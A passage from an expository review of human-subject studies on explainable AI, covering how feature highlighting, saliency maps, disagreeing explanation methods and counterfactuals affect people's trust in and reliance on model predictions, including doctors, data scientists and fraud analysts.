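| 97% accurate | Influential | 32% | 36% | 2.7 |
| 97% accurate | Random | 19% | 17% | 2.7 |
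| 76% accurate | None | 33% | 11% | 2.6 |
| 76% accurate | Influential | 27% | 12% | 2.6 |
| 76% accurate | Random | 19% | 13% | 2.2 |

Reported trust rose with accuracy, and the least accurate classifier scored about 2 regardless of the explanation. Highlighting words never increased reported trust. Highlighting random words significantly reduced trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy, so nonsensical explanations can make people more suspicious of a model.

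With the most accurate classifier, faithful highlighting made people report less trust but follow the classifier's mistakes much more often (36% of the time rather than 6%). They accepted its corrections only slightly more often. The evidence for what looks like a serious failure of reliance is thin, because each group had about 32 people and a classifier that is 97% accurate makes about one mistake in 15 tweets. The two percentages therefore represent roughly 11 people and two people.

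The 76% classifier is more relevant to hybrid workflows because its explanation was a local explanation of a fairly simple model. Papenmeier and colleagues had reset every weight in a linear model to +1 or −1, and they used those weights to choose which words to highlight. The highlighting didn't improve reliance, since people accepted slightly fewer correct labels and about as many incorrect ones as they did without it. But participants never saw the weights, so the experiment didn't test whether highlighting would help someone who could also read the model. It also used text instead of tabular data.

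Experts may judge an explanation by whether it matches what they already know. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend models that classified butterflies or chest X-rays. Each model came with an image in which the researchers highlighted a relevant or irrelevant area, and a score for how faithfully the highlighting reflected the model. The researchers invented the models and explanations, and told participants that each model was 97% accurate.

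Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). A relevant highlight raised doctors' average rating of the X-ray models by 1.81 points when the explanation had a high faithfulness score and by 1.11 points when the score was low. Many doctors were more willing to recommend a model because of a highlight that, according to its faithfulness score, barely reflected how the model worked. Higher faithfulness raised their ratings by 0.82 points for relevant highlights and 0.11 for irrelevant ones, but neither effect was significant after the team corrected for the number of tests.

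Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople respond to faithfulness instead. That finding is weaker, because only one of the four comparisons among laypeople was significant. The students who judged X-rays hardly responded to either quality.

The doctors' habit could be dangerous with real explanations, because a model can yield a plausible picture even if it isn't sensible. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues in which post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

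A readable model lets an expert check whether an explanation is faithful, but the expert may not do so. For example, the additive model for pneumonia learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. A doctor who looked at the asthma term would see that it contradicts her medical knowledge, and her distrust would be justified. If she looked only at local explanations for patients without asthma, the main features might all seem sensible and she might trust the model. Adding local explanations would then make her reliance on the model less justified if she read them instead of the model itself.

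### When explanations rank features differently

An explanation added to a readable model may rank the features differently than the model does. Two explanation methods can also rank them differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 US data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

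The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues based their measures on these concerns. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features that are in the same position, and sign agreement counts only shared features that push the prediction in the same direction.

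The two sets of reasons that the lender could give the refused applicant are both exact, but they disagree because they are for different questions about the same formula. Debt ranks second by size in both comparisons, but missed payments and income swap places. With k = 3, feature agreement and sign agreement are both 1, but rank agreement is only ⅓.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on several types of model, including logistic regression, which is interpretable when it has few features. That part of their work covers the combination directly, but it measured the explanations, not people's reliance on them. The methods disagreed about logistic regression too, though no more than about a neural network and often less. They also disagreed more on German credit data with 20 features than on Florida criminal records with seven.

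Much of the disagreement about logistic regression probably comes from differences in what the methods measure, since the team ran the sampling-based methods until further samples made little difference and calculated the Shapley values exactly on the criminal records. Logistic regression, the readable model, was also at least as accurate as the neural network. Both were right 84% of the time on the criminal records, and on the credit data logistic regression was right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the neural network.

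Such conflicts may be useful warnings, which is part of the case for combining two accounts of a model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proposes a related warning for researchers who use explanations to learn about the world. It hypothesises that when equally accurate models disagree in their predictions or explanations, the data are consistent with many different relationships, so any one explanation is less likely to describe the real one.

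When explanations conflict, people can also choose whichever one suits them. One data scientist whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed described two explanations of a refused loan. The data scientist said the prediction could be trusted if the explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal, but not if it showed bankruptcy counting against it. The model and its prediction were the same in both cases, so trust depended on which explanation method someone had run.

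The team then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies. When the explanations disagreed, 33% of the reasons people gave for choosing one were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and 32% were about which explanation better matched their intuition. Another 23% were that the data were tabular, which people saw as a reason to prefer LIME or SHAP. People chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and a method that multiplies each feature's value by the model's slope in 7%.

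The paper also reports that 12 of the 14 practitioners who answered the question (86%) used arbitrary rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements in their daily work. The other two suggested measuring fidelity, which is the most relevant check if they want to know what the model computes.

Anyone who wants to justify a decision could exploit these habits. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) found in two healthcare studies that participants trusted explanations from a method called Occlusion-1 significantly more than those from a competing method. A supplier who knew this could choose the more trusted method even if it were no more faithful.

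Conflict between explanations is a weaker warning when the model is readable, because both explanations can be exact. It also gives the lender more freedom to choose between them, since it can truthfully defend either one. A lender could limit this freedom by committing to a method and comparison group before it sees any applicants.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree more. It treats agreement as something developers can control and explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. Consistent explanations may be easier to use, but they are weaker evidence of fidelity if the developer trained the model to produce them. An officer would also see fewer disagreements between explanations, which might have served as warnings.

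### Experts at work

Most of these participants worked on simplified tasks. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) tested post-hoc explanations with three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. The retailer uses a random forest to score each transaction from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approves those below 500, declines those above 617, and sends most of the rest to the analysts. The forest is a black box, so the experiment is relevant to hybrids but did not test one.

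The analysts could approve, decline or escalate a transaction. The team measured the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. Wrongly blocking a $100 purchase counted as an $80 loss, because the customer might pay another way or never return. Missing a $100 fraud counted as a $300 loss. There were 500 real transactions in each condition:

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Frauds caught |
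|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 79.2 | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 49.3% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 38.4% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 38.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 | 29.9% |

The score alone saved the analysts almost 30 seconds per decision. None of the three real explanation methods significantly changed the revenue lost or the frauds caught, compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, another method for explaining trees, made the analysts significantly slower. Yet analysts were sure of their decisions over ten percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. Random and irrelevant explanations did not have this effect, so plausible content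 seems to have made the analysts more confident without making them more accurate.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect because each condition had only about 75 frauds, or about 15% of its transactions. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the data alone and ending with the random and irrelevant explanations. Practice should have made them faster, so it can't explain why TreeSHAP slowed them down, but the novelty of the charts might.

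In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, Jesus and colleagues found that explanations improved accuracy, but they made half the transactions fraudulent and counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that these simplifications exaggerated the benefit. They also criticise a trial in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous falls in patients' blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with an explained model than without any model, but nobody tested the model without its explanations.

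By contrast, explanations did improve reliance among the radiologists whom Hatherley and colleagues describe. The difference may be that a radiologist can look at the highlighted part of an X-ray and judge whether it contains a lesion, while a fraud analyst who learns that six features influenced a score may have nothing new to check. In interviews, the analysts asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted features related to past decisions and directed them to the relevant data.

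This suggests that explaining an interpretable model will help experts rely on the right predictions only if the explanation leads them to evidence they can check. For example, an analyst could see from the fraud model's formula how it weighed a mismatched address, but she would need to contact the customer to find out whether he had sent a gift.

### Trust in wrong predictions

Some newer experiments measure how people respond when a system is wrong. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), people without explanations agreed with 47% of a model's wrong predictions. Two methods that justified a prediction by showing similar examples raised this to 63% and 69%. With two other methods it was 45% and 48%, so the harm depended on the kind of explanation.

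People's own knowledge also affects whether they trust the right predictions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which studied answers from language models rather than tabular predictions, asked participants whether they could solve each problem themselves. Participants who were confident could check an answer without help, but those who were unsure were the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a brief account of its origin. If the same is true of readable models, an explanation could mislead the inexperienced loan officers who need it most.

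In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations as pictures, rules or ordinary language all raised scores on a trust questionnaire, with no significant difference between the three formats. The questionnaire measured the amount of trust, so these scores don't show whether people became better at spotting errors.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured people's behaviour rather than using a questionnaire. It compared ordinary counterfactuals, which give one value that would change a prediction, with counterfactuals that give a range of such values. Only the ranges significantly increased people's reliance on the system compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features. A lender can calculate such a range exactly from the three-term loan formula, but the range would correctly show what changes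 the formula's prediction even if that prediction were wrong about whether the applicant would repay.
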